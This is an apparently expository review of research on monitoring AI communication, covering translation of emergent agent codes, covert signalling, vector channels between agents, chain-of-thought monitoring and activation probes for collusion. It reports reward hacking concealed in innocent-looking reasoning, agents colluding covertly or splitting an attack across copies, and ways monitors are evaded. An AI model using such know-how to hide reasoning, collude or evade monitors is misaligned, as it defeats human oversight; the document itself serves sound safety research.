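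AI codebreakers can also fail because they stop trying. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, found that unguided models gave up when earlier papers described a line of attack as blocked. They solved a 15-year-old public challenge on a reduced version of the hash function Keccak by using a system that pushed agents to question such claims and had separate agents check the results. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt in which one of Anthropic's researchers complains that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". An AI overseer that reports a message as unreadable may have barely tried to read it, so its report should include what it tried.

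Experts treat a failure to break a system as evidence of its security when the effort was serious. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a quantum attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The attack is far from practical. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without a special algebraic structure, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls this "meaningful evidence" for the security of those systems. The failure is more informative because the same project found a new attack on structured lattices, so its methods could find such weaknesses. The group also asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each.

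These projects all attacked schemes with published designs, and in many cases a program could confirm that an attack worked. None had a model read a code that AI systems had learned. The parameters of such systems specify the code, but as millions of unexplained numbers, and there may be no way to check a proposed translation.

### Whether the broken schemes are typical

NeuraCrypt and neural key exchange may be poor guides to other encodings, because people are more likely to write about schemes that somebody broke. The benchmark gives some idea of how often codebreakers succeed: 51 of its 183 candidates from four US standards competitions (28%) have known practical attacks. That count includes four whose attacks were too slow for the set of 49. The true proportion could be higher, because experts paid little attention to some of the early losers. It could also be slightly lower among all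 candidates, because the list leaves out most of the winners. Either way, two famous cases don't show that a determined codebreaker always succeeds.

But the designers of those candidates were trying to withstand expert attack. Training a code against one eavesdropper does not protect it against attackers in general, so learned codes may be easier to break. No comparable count exists for encodings whose main evidence of security is that a neural network failed to read them. Carlini and colleagues had completely broken one other scheme for encoding private training data before NeuraCrypt, but a success rate cannot be calculated from two successes alone.

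Selection matters less for the comparison within each case. The learned attackers and the codebreakers faced the same scheme with similar information, and only the codebreakers succeeded. This refutes the claim that whatever defeats a trained network will defeat every other reader. Estimating how often the claim fails would require researchers to report unsuccessful attacks as well. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports both outcomes for a small set of published schemes. AI agents showed that eight were faulty and found no attack on three others.

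## Languages that agents develop, and how outsiders have read them

NeuraCrypt and neural key exchange were designed to keep information from outsiders. Most AI systems that develop their own code are trained to complete a task together, not to hide information, and outsiders can't read their messages because they haven't been taught the language. The field that studies such codes is called *emergent communication*.

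### How a code forms

The most common experiment is the *reference game*. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of these artificial languages, counts 43 papers that use minor variations of it. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes a round of the game:

1. A speaker network sees a target, such as a photograph of a giraffe, and sends a string of symbols.
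2. A listener network receives the symbols, looks at several candidates and chooses one.
3. The round succeeds if the listener chose the target, and training adjusts both networks to make success more likely.

At first the symbols mean nothing and the listener guesses. If the speaker happens to send symbol 17 slightly more often for giraffes, and the listener happens to choose a giraffe when it receives 17, training strengthens both tendencies. Another symbol would have worked as well, so the networks settle on this one by chance.

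Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, had agents play the game with photographs of everyday scenes. Each message had six symbols from a set of 64, and the listener chose among ten photographs. Trained pairs were right 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how similar the photographs were, compared with 14% for untrained pairs.

The agents reuse the same code, so an outsider who can't read their messages lacks a dictionary rather than a random key that changes with every message. In the games that Levy and colleagues ran, 93% to 99% of test messages had already occurred in training. Anyone with a record of the training messages and their photographs could have looked up nearly all of those.

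An outsider with a complete dictionary of the agents' language might still find no words for human concepts such as "giraffe." Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that two agents' internal representations of pictures matched each other almost perfectly but did not capture what kinds of object the pictures showed. As *Interpretable agent communication from scratch with a generic visual processor* recounts, agents trained on real photographs could also use their code to communicate about blobs of random noise, so their symbols seem to have stood partly for low-level image features.

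### Showing that messages matter without reading them

Researchers can establish that agents are using a code before anyone deciphers it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, where agents' messages depend statistically on what they saw or what they do, from *positive listening*, where the messages agents receive change their behaviour.

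Lowe and colleagues trained agents on small games in which each player chooses an action and a table gives the payoffs. In some cases an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. The signalling was a by-product of the task and the networks' design. A monitor that decoded those messages would have learned what the sender was about to do, but would have been wrong to conclude that the agents were coordinating.

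To measure listening, the researchers proposed the *causal influence of communication*. Testers put the listener in a situation, substitute each message the speaker might have sent, and record how likely the listener is to take each action. They calculate the mutual information between message and action in that situation, then average over many situations.

Measuring a message's effect on the listener requires changing the message while keeping the situation fixed. Suppose the speaker always truthfully announces whether it will play 0 or 1. In half the rounds the listener does best by playing the same number, and in the other half by playing the opposite one. Over all the rounds, the listener plays 0 and 1 equally often after either announcement, so a simple comparison of messages and actions shows zero bits of information. But within any single round, the announcement completely determines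 the listener's choice, so the causal measure gives one bit.

Neither test requires a translation, but the signalling test requires a record of the speaker's observations or actions, and the listening test requires a copy of the listener that testers can run. Testers have to choose substitute messages carefully, because a listener that has never received an empty message may react to one strangely. Denamganaï therefore replays logged situations with other messages that the speaker could plausibly have sent. He also notes that competing agents may ignore a message because they distrust it, so a weak reaction does not mean the listener failed to understand.

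### Translating a message by what it leads a listener to believe

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to produce a dictionary matching agents' vectors with short English phrases. In one task, a driving game, two cars that could not see each other had to reach their destinations without colliding. The agents exchanged vectors of 64 numbers, while people playing the same game used ordinary words.

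The researchers treated two messages as equivalent if they would lead a listener to believe the same things about the speaker's situation. Let z be a message, x_a what the speaker sees and x_b what the listener sees. The belief that the message produces is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

which follows from Bayes' rule if one knows how likely the speaker is to send z in each situation. The translator calculates this belief for the agent's vector and for each phrase that people used. It then chooses the phrase whose belief is closest, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the situations in which the vector is likely to occur.

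This takes a lot of data. The outsider needs the agent itself or a good model of when it sends each message, a way to generate possible situations, and examples of people doing the same task. For the driving game, Andreas and colleagues recorded nearly 400 human games containing more than 2,000 messages, and set aside 100 of the games for testing.

The translations were tested by asking a listener which of two situations the speaker had been in, so guessing would score 50%. The human listener was a simulation that agreed with real people 77% of the time on this task.

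| Speaker | Listener | Translation | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | None needed | 85% |
| Human | Simulated human | None needed | 77% |
| Agent | Simulated human | By matching beliefs | 57% |
| Agent | Simulated human | Random phrase | 50% |
| Agent | Simulated human | Most likely phrase in the same situations | 45% |

The translation recovered some of the meaning, but much less than another agent could get from the same vectors. On simpler games about colours and birds, matching beliefs also beat the other two methods. In the colour game, the simulated human did slightly better with translated agent messages than with human descriptions, apparently because the agent had a better strategy for describing colours.

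Success at the shared task was a poor guide to translation quality. When the researchers translated human drivers' messages for an agent, 67% of games ended successfully, compared with 64% when the translations were random. A translation can also produce the right action by creating a false belief. In one example, translating "hexagon" as "few" sides makes the listener pull the correct lever, even though "many" would be more accurate. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs, and proved that this reduces performance only slightly. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the average divergence between the beliefs is at most D, an ideal listener loses at most √(2D). For a divergence of 0.02 nats, the loss is at most 0.2.

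The method always returns the closest phrase in its list, however poor the match. If two agents were discussing something that no human player ever mentioned, a monitor using this dictionary would see an ordinary remark about driving. The monitor should also report the remaining divergence between the message and the phrase, which would show that the translation was a bad fit.

### Working backwards from actions

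An outsider often can't see what the speaker saw. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) studies an outsider that sees only the messages and the moves the listener then makes. The speaker knows which square of a 25-square grid is the goal, and the listener has to go there. The outsider knows the rules but not the goal or the listener's starting position.

If an efficient listener moves right twice and up once, then stops, the goal cannot be in the two leftmost columns or the bottom row. The outsider repeats this for every game with the same message and keeps only the squares consistent with all of them.

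Cope and McBurney trained a network to make this kind of inference. Using a policy for playing the game well and a model of how each move changes the grid, it searched for starting positions and goals that would explain the observed moves. It identified 12 of the 25 goals exactly, missed another 12 by one step, and missed the last by two. Guessing would find the right square only 4% of the time, and even the misses were close, so the network had learned roughly what the messages meant.

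Conditions favoured decoding because the researchers chose which message stood for each goal instead of letting agents develop a code, and because the listener followed the same policy that the decoder used to interpret its moves. The method also assumes that the outsider knows what the agents are trying to achieve. If the agents were secretly pursuing another goal, the decoder might give their messages plausible but wrong meanings.

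### Translating with no paired examples

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines when it may be possible to translate a language from its messages alone. The proposed translator needs a collection of messages and a *prior*, a model that estimates how plausible any English text is. The translator compares many ways of translating the whole collection and chooses the one that produces the most plausible English.

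For example, suppose an English speaker has three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which. *Bwytaodd* appears in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and "shark" is the only word that does that in the speaker's English examples. The speaker can work out the other words by similar reasoning. Only a few assignments of meanings make all the sentences plausible, even though no word can be decoded on its own.

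Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a model in which each sentence states a relation between two things. They prove that, with at least 99% probability, the share of sentences translated wrongly is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

n is the number of things the English prior covers, and r is how many of them the unknown language refers to. d is the average number of relations per thing, m is the number of available messages, and α measures how much the two languages agree about the world, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

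Collecting four times as many messages halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If α is halved, d must quadruple to keep the first term the same. A rich language is therefore easier to translate, because wrong dictionaries soon produce implausible statements. The researchers confirmed the pattern with small artificial languages. In one experiment, the translator had to match nine things to nine of ten candidates, which can be done in about 3.6 million ways.

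The theorem concerns the best-scoring translator and doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. It also suggests that very simple codes may be the hardest to translate. If two agents exchange only two symbols, equally often and in no pattern, an outsider can't tell from the messages alone which one means "yes". A more capable reader would fail too, but watching what the listener does after each symbol might settle the question at once.

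Levy and colleagues tried unsupervised translation on codes from their photograph games. They gave a translation model the agents' messages and a separate collection of English picture captions, without telling it which caption belonged with which message. They scored the translations against human captions using BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100. The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on the type of game, and translations of untrained agents' messages scored 0.07. The same method scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, though it had fewer of those to learn from.

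The translations often named the main objects in a photograph but missed details, and some added objects that were not there. On a separate measure of how well a text fits a picture, the translations scored up to 0.19, compared with 0.29 for human captions and 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages. An overseer could perhaps use such translations to learn the general topic of a conversation, but should not rely on them for the details of a plan. The method also needs English text on the agents' subject, which an overseer may not have if that subject is unknown.

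When the researchers trained new agents on the same game from different random starting values, different photographs translated well from each pair's code. They conclude that each pair had developed a distinct language. A monitor that can read one pair's messages may therefore have to start again with the next pair, even if the networks and the task are the same.

### Speakers that gain when an outsider fails

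Some researchers give agents a reason to obscure their messages. In *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022) had a speaker and listener learn to refer to objects without revealing them to an adversary. The pair could develop covert signals if they had more training time or shared knowledge that the adversary lacked. Training against the adversary also produced languages with fewer messages and more meanings per message.

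An adversary that lost because it had less training might catch up once the code stopped changing, as the retrained Eves did. More training might not help if the pair relied on shared knowledge to choose between a message's several meanings. *Know your audience* (2022) used a similar reward with a speaker that already knew a human language and two listeners that perceived things differently. The speaker learned to adapt its descriptions to these listeners, so a description could work for one listener and not the other even though it contained no invented words.

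Actions can reveal a secret too, and agents can learn to hide it without ever meeting an observer. In Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Alice moved around a five-by-five grid towards a goal in either the top left or the top right corner. The researchers trained Alice to maximise

reward + β × I(A; G | S)

where the last term is the mutual information between Alice's action A and its goal G, given its current position S. A positive β rewards Alice for revealing the goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding it. When hiding, Alice went straight up for as long as it could and turned towards the correct corner only at the end.

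The researchers then stopped training Alice and trained Bob to infer the goal from Alice's movements and reach it himself. They trained ten Bobs for each of five Alices and used the best Bob for each Alice. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice was hiding it than when she was revealing it.

In another game, each agent needed a key to open a door. Alice could collect the key for the correct door, which revealed the goal, or take a longer route to a master key that opened both doors. Without a reward for hiding the goal, Alice never took the master key, and Bob reached the door first or at the same time in nearly every game. With the reward, Alice took the longer route about half the time, and Bob won or tied in far fewer than half the games.

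These Bobs were new attackers, and Alice's training had not adapted to any of them. Alice limited what its actions revealed about the goal to any observer, so a better observer could not have recovered the missing information. But Alice eventually had to turn towards a corner, and Bob could then see the goal. A monitor in Bob's position would read the intention, but perhaps too late to intervene.

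### People and models reading the same codes

Few experiments have compared how well people and AI systems read these codes. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) used models that could already read, write and interpret pictures, including GPT-4o. They asked one model, the speaker, to invent a vocabulary for ten pictures and use it to describe one of them. In the covert version, they told the speaker to make the description clear to its partner but opaque to an uninformed overseer. Models produced strings such as "Plo Rond Cen", which stood for yellow ovals in the centre of a light-blue flag.

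Fifteen people read GPT-4o's descriptions of invented flags and tried to pick each flag from ten candidates. They were right 85% of the time when the descriptions were in ordinary English and 31% when they were in the covert code; guessing would give 10%. Identifying one of ten equally likely flags takes 3.32 bits. The last column below uses the cross-entropy bound to convert each score for the covert code into the minimum information leaked.

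| Reader of GPT-4o's covert code | Correct | Minimum leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the speaker's vocabulary | 98% | 3.12 bits |
| GPT-4o after inventing its own vocabulary for the same flags | 71% | 1.53 bits |
| GPT-4o with no warning that a code was in use | 53% | 0.83 bits |
| People | 31% | 0.24 bits |

The human participants' score was close to the 33% average of four uninformed models, whose scores ranged from 12% to 53%, so a single comparison between humans and AI would hide large differences between models. The participants read the code without its vocabulary and could rely only on their knowledge of ordinary language. Their score measures how readable the code was at first sight. A codebreaker who collected hundreds of descriptions with the corresponding flags would probably do much better.

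People also struggled with codes that nobody meant to hide. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for an efficient language, people chose the right flag only 43% of the time, while another copy of GPT-4o did so 71% of the time. These descriptions were limited to one word, while the English and covert ones could have five, so their length may explain part of the drop. Even when not asked for a new language, GPT-4o sometimes invented words such as "blorple" when it had to describe a picture in one word.

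The copy that invented its own vocabulary is especially relevant to monitoring. It never saw the speaker's vocabulary, but it had the same pictures and probably similar habits of inventing words, which acted as a shared context. Inventing a vocabulary raised the score of Pixtral, a weaker model, from 22% to 62%. A monitor built from the same model as the speaker might therefore read more if its operators first asked it to invent a code for the same situation.

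Being the same model as the speaker helped less when the reader had no warning. On covert flag descriptions by Qwen, another of the models, an uninformed copy of Qwen scored 26% and an uninformed GPT-4o scored 46%. But after both had invented their own vocabularies, Qwen scored 59% and GPT-4o scored 48%. General ability seems to have mattered more than similarity to the speaker for reading an unexpected code, but less for reconstructing it.

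A language can be easier for people to read when people help develop it. Carmeli and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues in which pairs of people, pairs of language models and mixed pairs all developed shared vocabularies. The mixed pairs' conventions were closer to human ones. Training agents partly with human partners might therefore make their messages easier to oversee, at least while the agents still need those partners.

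### Vectors in place of text

Language-model agents normally communicate in text, but engineers have begun to let them exchange internal vectors directly. Engineers usually do this to save computation or preserve information, not to avoid a monitor. The vector behind a word can also reflect other words the model might have produced, and this information is lost when an agent sends only the word.

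*Beyond tokens* distinguishes several kinds of vector that a model could send. A *hidden state* is one layer's output for one piece of text. The *KV cache* is a larger store of "key" and "value" vectors from every layer, which the model uses as it generates text. The keys, which are unrelated to encryption keys, help the model find the relevant parts of what it has already processed.

In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), an agent sends the last hidden state it computed before choosing each word. A small adapter network processes these hidden states before they reach the receiver. An overseer could intercept them before this processing and run the model's final step to see which words each one favoured. This would give a rough transcript, but the receiver might use information in the hidden states that the transcript left out.

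When the agents are copies of one model, a KV cache needs no translation. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that the sender's cache has the right dimensions for the receiver, which can continue from it as if it had processed the text itself. A person could not tell what the same numbers meant. The gap between human and machine readers is probably wider here than for any other learned code, even though nobody has hidden anything. An overseer with another copy of the model could load the cache and ask the copy what it contains, but would depend on the copy's answers.

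This would be harder for a monitor based on another model. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), different models generally need a learned transformation before one can use the other's cache. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) notes that models tend to represent broadly comparable features, but their layers do not correspond neatly. If such a monitor failed to decode a cache, the reason might only be that nobody had trained the transformation well, so the failure would be little evidence of what a copy of the sender could read.

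Researchers disagree about how much these vectors improve on text. *KVMARK* says they consistently give higher accuracy than text on mathematics, common-sense and programming tests. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which a vector channel matched text but never beat it. The paper also warns that a channel may carry little information even when the agents seem to be communicating, which would leave a monitor little to read.

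*Draft-KV* (2026) examines whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache it receives. Its method trains the system to reconstruct text from the transmitted vectors before using them for a task. Requiring this step could help overseers by giving them text to read. But successful reconstruction shows only that the vectors contain the text. They could also carry a second message without changing the reconstruction.

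## Language-model monitors in experiments and in real training runs

When AI systems communicate in ordinary language, their developers can have another language model read the messages. This monitor has to interpret text in a language it was trained on, usually without the labelled examples of a hidden code that Eve has. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) had two models read the public discussions of committees of AI agents and judge whether each agent was secretly coordinating with others.

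The monitor took no part in developing the agents' code, so the code has not adapted to it. This is an advantage over a co-trained eavesdropper, but the monitor's answer is harder to interpret because testers cannot calculate a minimum leakage from a "no" as they can from Eve's errors.

### Written reasoning as a message

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and monitors often read it along with the messages between agents. It can be treated as a message from the model to itself, because the model uses everything it has written so far to produce the next step. The sender and receiver are the same network, so they share every habit of expression.

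The comparison holds only when the later steps depend on what the text says. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, describe three ways in which written reasoning can mislead a monitor, and a test for each:

| Problem | What the model does | Test | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationalisation | Settles on an answer, then writes a justification | Remove the reasoning | The answer stays as likely |
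| Internalised reasoning | Calculates internally while writing irrelevant text | Substitute reasoning about another task | The answer stays as likely |
| Encoded reasoning | Uses the text according to a private convention | Reword the text but keep its meaning | The answer becomes less likely |

Only encoded reasoning resembles a message in cipher. In the other two cases, the text does not contain the real reasoning, so better decoding would not reveal it. The reasoning can still pass from one step to the next because later steps use the model's internal vectors for earlier words as well as the words themselves. Alice had no such second channel to Bob in the experiments with Eve.

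Each test compares the probability p that the model gives its answer after the original reasoning with the probability p′ after the change. For removal, the score is

(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% with its reasoning and 10% without it, the score is 0.91, which means the answer depended heavily on the reasoning. If both probabilities are 90%, the score is zero. The rewording test uses the same formula with the sign reversed, so a fall from 90% to 10% when the reasoning is reworded scores −0.91 and suggests the model relied on the exact wording.

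Liu and colleagues tried the tests on versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, that they had trained to have one of these problems. To produce encoded reasoning, they used a fixed codebook to replace the numerals and important words in 5,000 worked examples for each of three kinds of puzzle. The tests detected all three problems and could tell them apart. Like Denamganaï's rewording test for market agents, these tests can reveal a code without anyone deciphering it. But they require access to the model's probabilities, and they could miss a code based on something that rewording preserves, such as the order of the steps.

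### When a verdict becomes part of training

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a developer uses a monitor's verdicts to train the monitored model. They used a separate language model, such as GPT-4o, to read the reasoning of more advanced models and flag misbehaviour. One kind was *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by tampering with the tests a program is supposed to pass.

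In Liu and colleagues' summary of the main findings, monitoring models' reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring their actions alone. But when training directly penalised "bad thoughts", the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving.

Google later found a similar effect in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's figures. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more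 common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start correspond to 126 at the end. Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. That fall is much smaller than the 61% drop in telltale vocabulary, so the model probably also used fewer of those words when it did mention a hack. An overseer who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

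In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning during training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although two small runs can't establish how large the effect would be in a production model. Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The model adapted to the penalty much as a code adapts to a co-trained Eve, so the monitor's later failure is similarly weak evidence that other readers would fail too. A monitor with fixed instructions may be even easier to evade than Eve, because Eve kept learning as the code changed.

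Alice had to keep her message readable to Bob, so the content remained in what she sent, where a fresh attacker could look for it. But a model that cheats on a test doesn't need to write that it is cheating. If later steps don't use the admission, training can remove it from the text, and then no other reader of that text could recover it. Google could still identify silent hacks from evidence in the solutions.

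An overseer who suspects this kind of adaptation can therefore try a different monitor, one that had no influence on the training. It may detect misbehaviour that the model has learned to describe in innocent terms. If the new monitor finds nothing either, the overseer can compare the model's reasoning with its actions. Bad actions with harmless reasoning suggest that the model has left something out of its reasoning.

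### The case for relying on a monitor

Monitors of written reasoning have an important advantage over Eve, because a model that hides its reasoning may become worse at the task. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had difficulty hiding their reasoning when they had to write it down to do the task. The same year, Guo, Sleight and Roger found in *All Code, No Thought* that models often reasoned much less accurately in a cipher than in ordinary language, even when they could translate the cipher well.

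A model planning a complicated act of sabotage will probably make mistakes if it works out the plan without writing. If it writes in a cipher, its reasoning gets worse, and the strange text may arouse suspicion. If it writes in plain language, the monitor can read the plan. So when a competent monitor finds nothing, that is good evidence that the model did not plan any sabotage of that difficulty. The monitor doesn't need to be as capable as the model, because following a plan is often easier than devising one.

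Written reasoning can help a model a great deal. Liu and colleagues chose three puzzles that Qwen3-4B, another small model, solved less than 20% of the time without written reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. If a harmful task showed the same gap, a model of that kind could rarely complete it without writing something down.

This argument is strongest when the developers have not trained the model on its written reasoning. It also assumes that nobody has trained the model to use a cipher. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in one while it planted a backdoor, so a model's poor performance in an unfamiliar cipher does not show that it cannot learn to use one. A task that is too hard for one model to do without written reasoning may also be easy for its successor.

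### Newer models and unwritten reasoning

The argument from hard tasks is weaker for the most capable models of 2026, which no longer need to write out their reasoning on some tasks that once required it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI researchers that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. It also cites work by Nanda showing that Astra can solve complex reasoning problems without writing out any steps, and work by Subramani on Astra's strong performance on problems that require several linked steps.

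One possible explanation is that Astra is more capable and needs fewer written steps. Another is its design. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. Such a model, also called a *looped* model, passes its internal vectors through the same layers several times before it chooses each word. This lets it do more calculation per word, which might leave less to write down.

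Wang and colleagues tested the second explanation on Ouro, a family of small looped models whose number of passes can be changed. In five of their eight tasks, they gave the model a question and told it that the user's guess was a particular answer, which was in fact correct. A monitor then checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged using the guess. Since the model would sometimes have been right anyway, they defined a score that allows for this:

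1. They measured how often the model was right with the guess, a, and without it, b.
2. At least (a − b)/a of the correct answers with the guess must then be due to it.
3. They divided the proportion of correct answers that the monitor flagged by this minimum, and capped the result at 1.

If the model is right in all four attempts with the guess and in one of four without it, the guess accounts for at least 75% of the correct answers with the guess. A monitor that flags two of those four attempts scores 0.5/0.75, or 67%.

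Wang and colleagues also told the models to conceal their use of the guess. Under that instruction, doubling the number of passes from the usual four made the smaller Ouro model harder to monitor on three tasks:

| Task | Score with four passes | Score with eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores for written reasoning were fairly stable. Changes in accuracy or in the length of the reasoning didn't fully explain the declines. In some examples, the model treated the guess as a way to check its answer instead of admitting that the answer came from it, and in others it didn't mention the guess.

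Looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, so looping alone probably doesn't determine how hard a model is to monitor. But the Ouro models have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and this experiment can't establish what makes Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

Some models can also control what they write better than developers had realised. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a test of how well a model can control its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. Monitors may have been reading a model's reasoning for months before anyone measured how easily the model could have changed it.

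There is still a good case for monitoring hard tasks, but developers have to make it again for every model, because results from an older model don't show what the current one can do. When a monitor flags nothing on a particular task, that is informative if the current model fails at the task both without written reasoning and when it writes in a code.

### A key that nobody issued

A monitor can be able to read a message but lack the context that gives it a second meaning. If one friend writes to another "see you at the usual place", a stranger understands every word but doesn't know where they will meet. If the stranger knows that the friends use four cafés equally often, the message still leaves the stranger with two bits of uncertainty. The friend who receives it has none, because the friends' past meetings give them shared context that serves as a key.

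Let M be the meeting place, C the message and K the friends' shared history. The message leaks nothing about the meeting place to the stranger, so I(M;C) = 0, but it leaks two bits to someone who knows the history, so I(M;C | K) = 2. Greater intelligence would not help the stranger work out the meeting place from the message alone, but with a record of past meetings, even a less intelligent stranger might work it out at once.

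Language-model agents can gain the same kind of advantage over a monitor. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor that read each message in isolation approved messages that gave more information to an experienced partner than to a newcomer.

Giving the monitor the agents' full history removes the part of their advantage that comes from past exchanges. This may not be enough if the agents also share expectations from their training, which no log records. The experiments with invented vocabularies suggest that a monitor built from the same model may be able to reconstruct some of these expectations. Testers can use Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap to compare readers with and without such knowledge.

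Context can also be spread across several conversations. Mohsin and Rahman describe work by Makins and colleagues (2026) in which several copies of a model divided an attack among themselves. Monitors that checked one copy at a time missed the attack unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. Each monitor could interpret the text it checked, but the evidence of the attack was in the combination of texts from different copies.

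### Reading activations instead of messages

Because text may not contain the evidence, some researchers monitor the model's *activations*, the internal vectors it calculates as it reads and writes. A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a pattern in these vectors. Developers label activations from colluding and honest agents, then train the probe to find the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe then scores new agents by how far their activations lie in that direction.

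Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built NARCBench, a benchmark for such probes, in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. In its main part, a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In some runs, two of the agents have secret instructions to push the committee towards the worse option and can plan in a private channel hidden from the monitor. The researchers trained their probes on 50 of these scenarios across 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, and tested each field with probes trained on the others. They used AUROC to measure how well the probes ranked colluding runs above honest ones.

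On the familiar kind of scenario, every model that they tested reached an AUROC of 1.00. On new kinds, the results varied greatly.

The probes were almost perfect on a card game in which one player used ordinary table talk to send a partner hidden information about the cards. The best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 for every model, even though the probes had been trained only on committees. The probes detected that something was wrong without decoding any of the signals. Language models that read the transcripts could not tell honest games from dishonest ones without help. When Claude Sonnet was given a few examples from the committee data, it caught 11 of the 20 dishonest games.

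They did less well on six other new kinds of scenario, including sabotaging a code review and slanting a news story. A useful monitor has to keep false alarms rare, so Rose and colleagues set the threshold to allow alarms in only 1% of honest runs. In their test of Llama-3.1-70B, the best probing method then caught 38% of the colluding runs and raised no alarm in the other 62%.

Detection was worse still when nobody had told the agents to collude. In an experiment adapted from work by Shi and colleagues, pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault stopped them from sending enough of it to check properly. The researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five detection methods scored about 0.5, or chance, and the best scored 0.73.

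Another language model found written evidence of coordination in only two of the 229 rounds, so reading the text would hardly have helped. Rose and colleagues don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or merely judged badly. If they judged badly, the probes' low scores would be less of a failure, since there may have been no secret plan to find.

### What the probes had learned

The probes may also have scored near-perfectly on familiar scenarios because every colluder in them had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could score well by detecting that instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it.

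Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused to follow it. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell the refusers from the colluders. A new probe trained with refusers among the honest examples separated the two groups perfectly. Its performance collapsed when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, leaving only what each agent had written in public.

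| Agents the probe had to tell apart | How the researchers trained the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | On colluders and ordinary honest agents | 0.46 |
| Colluders and refusers | With refusers among the honest examples | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | With refusers among the honest examples | 0.61 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | On agents that chose freely whether to collude | 0.73 |

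The fall from 1.00 to 0.61 may exaggerate the problem, because removing the instruction also gave the probe a kind of input it had not been trained on. With two other models, and on a code-review task, the score without the instruction was between 0.75 and 0.80. The score of the probe in the last row fell less after the same change. Its developers had given 2,362 agents an identical choice about whether to join the collusion, and trained the probe to separate the 1,802 that joined from the 560 that refused. The probe could not use the instruction to tell the two groups apart, so the activations must have contained some information about the decision. As a monitor, a probe of this kind still caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

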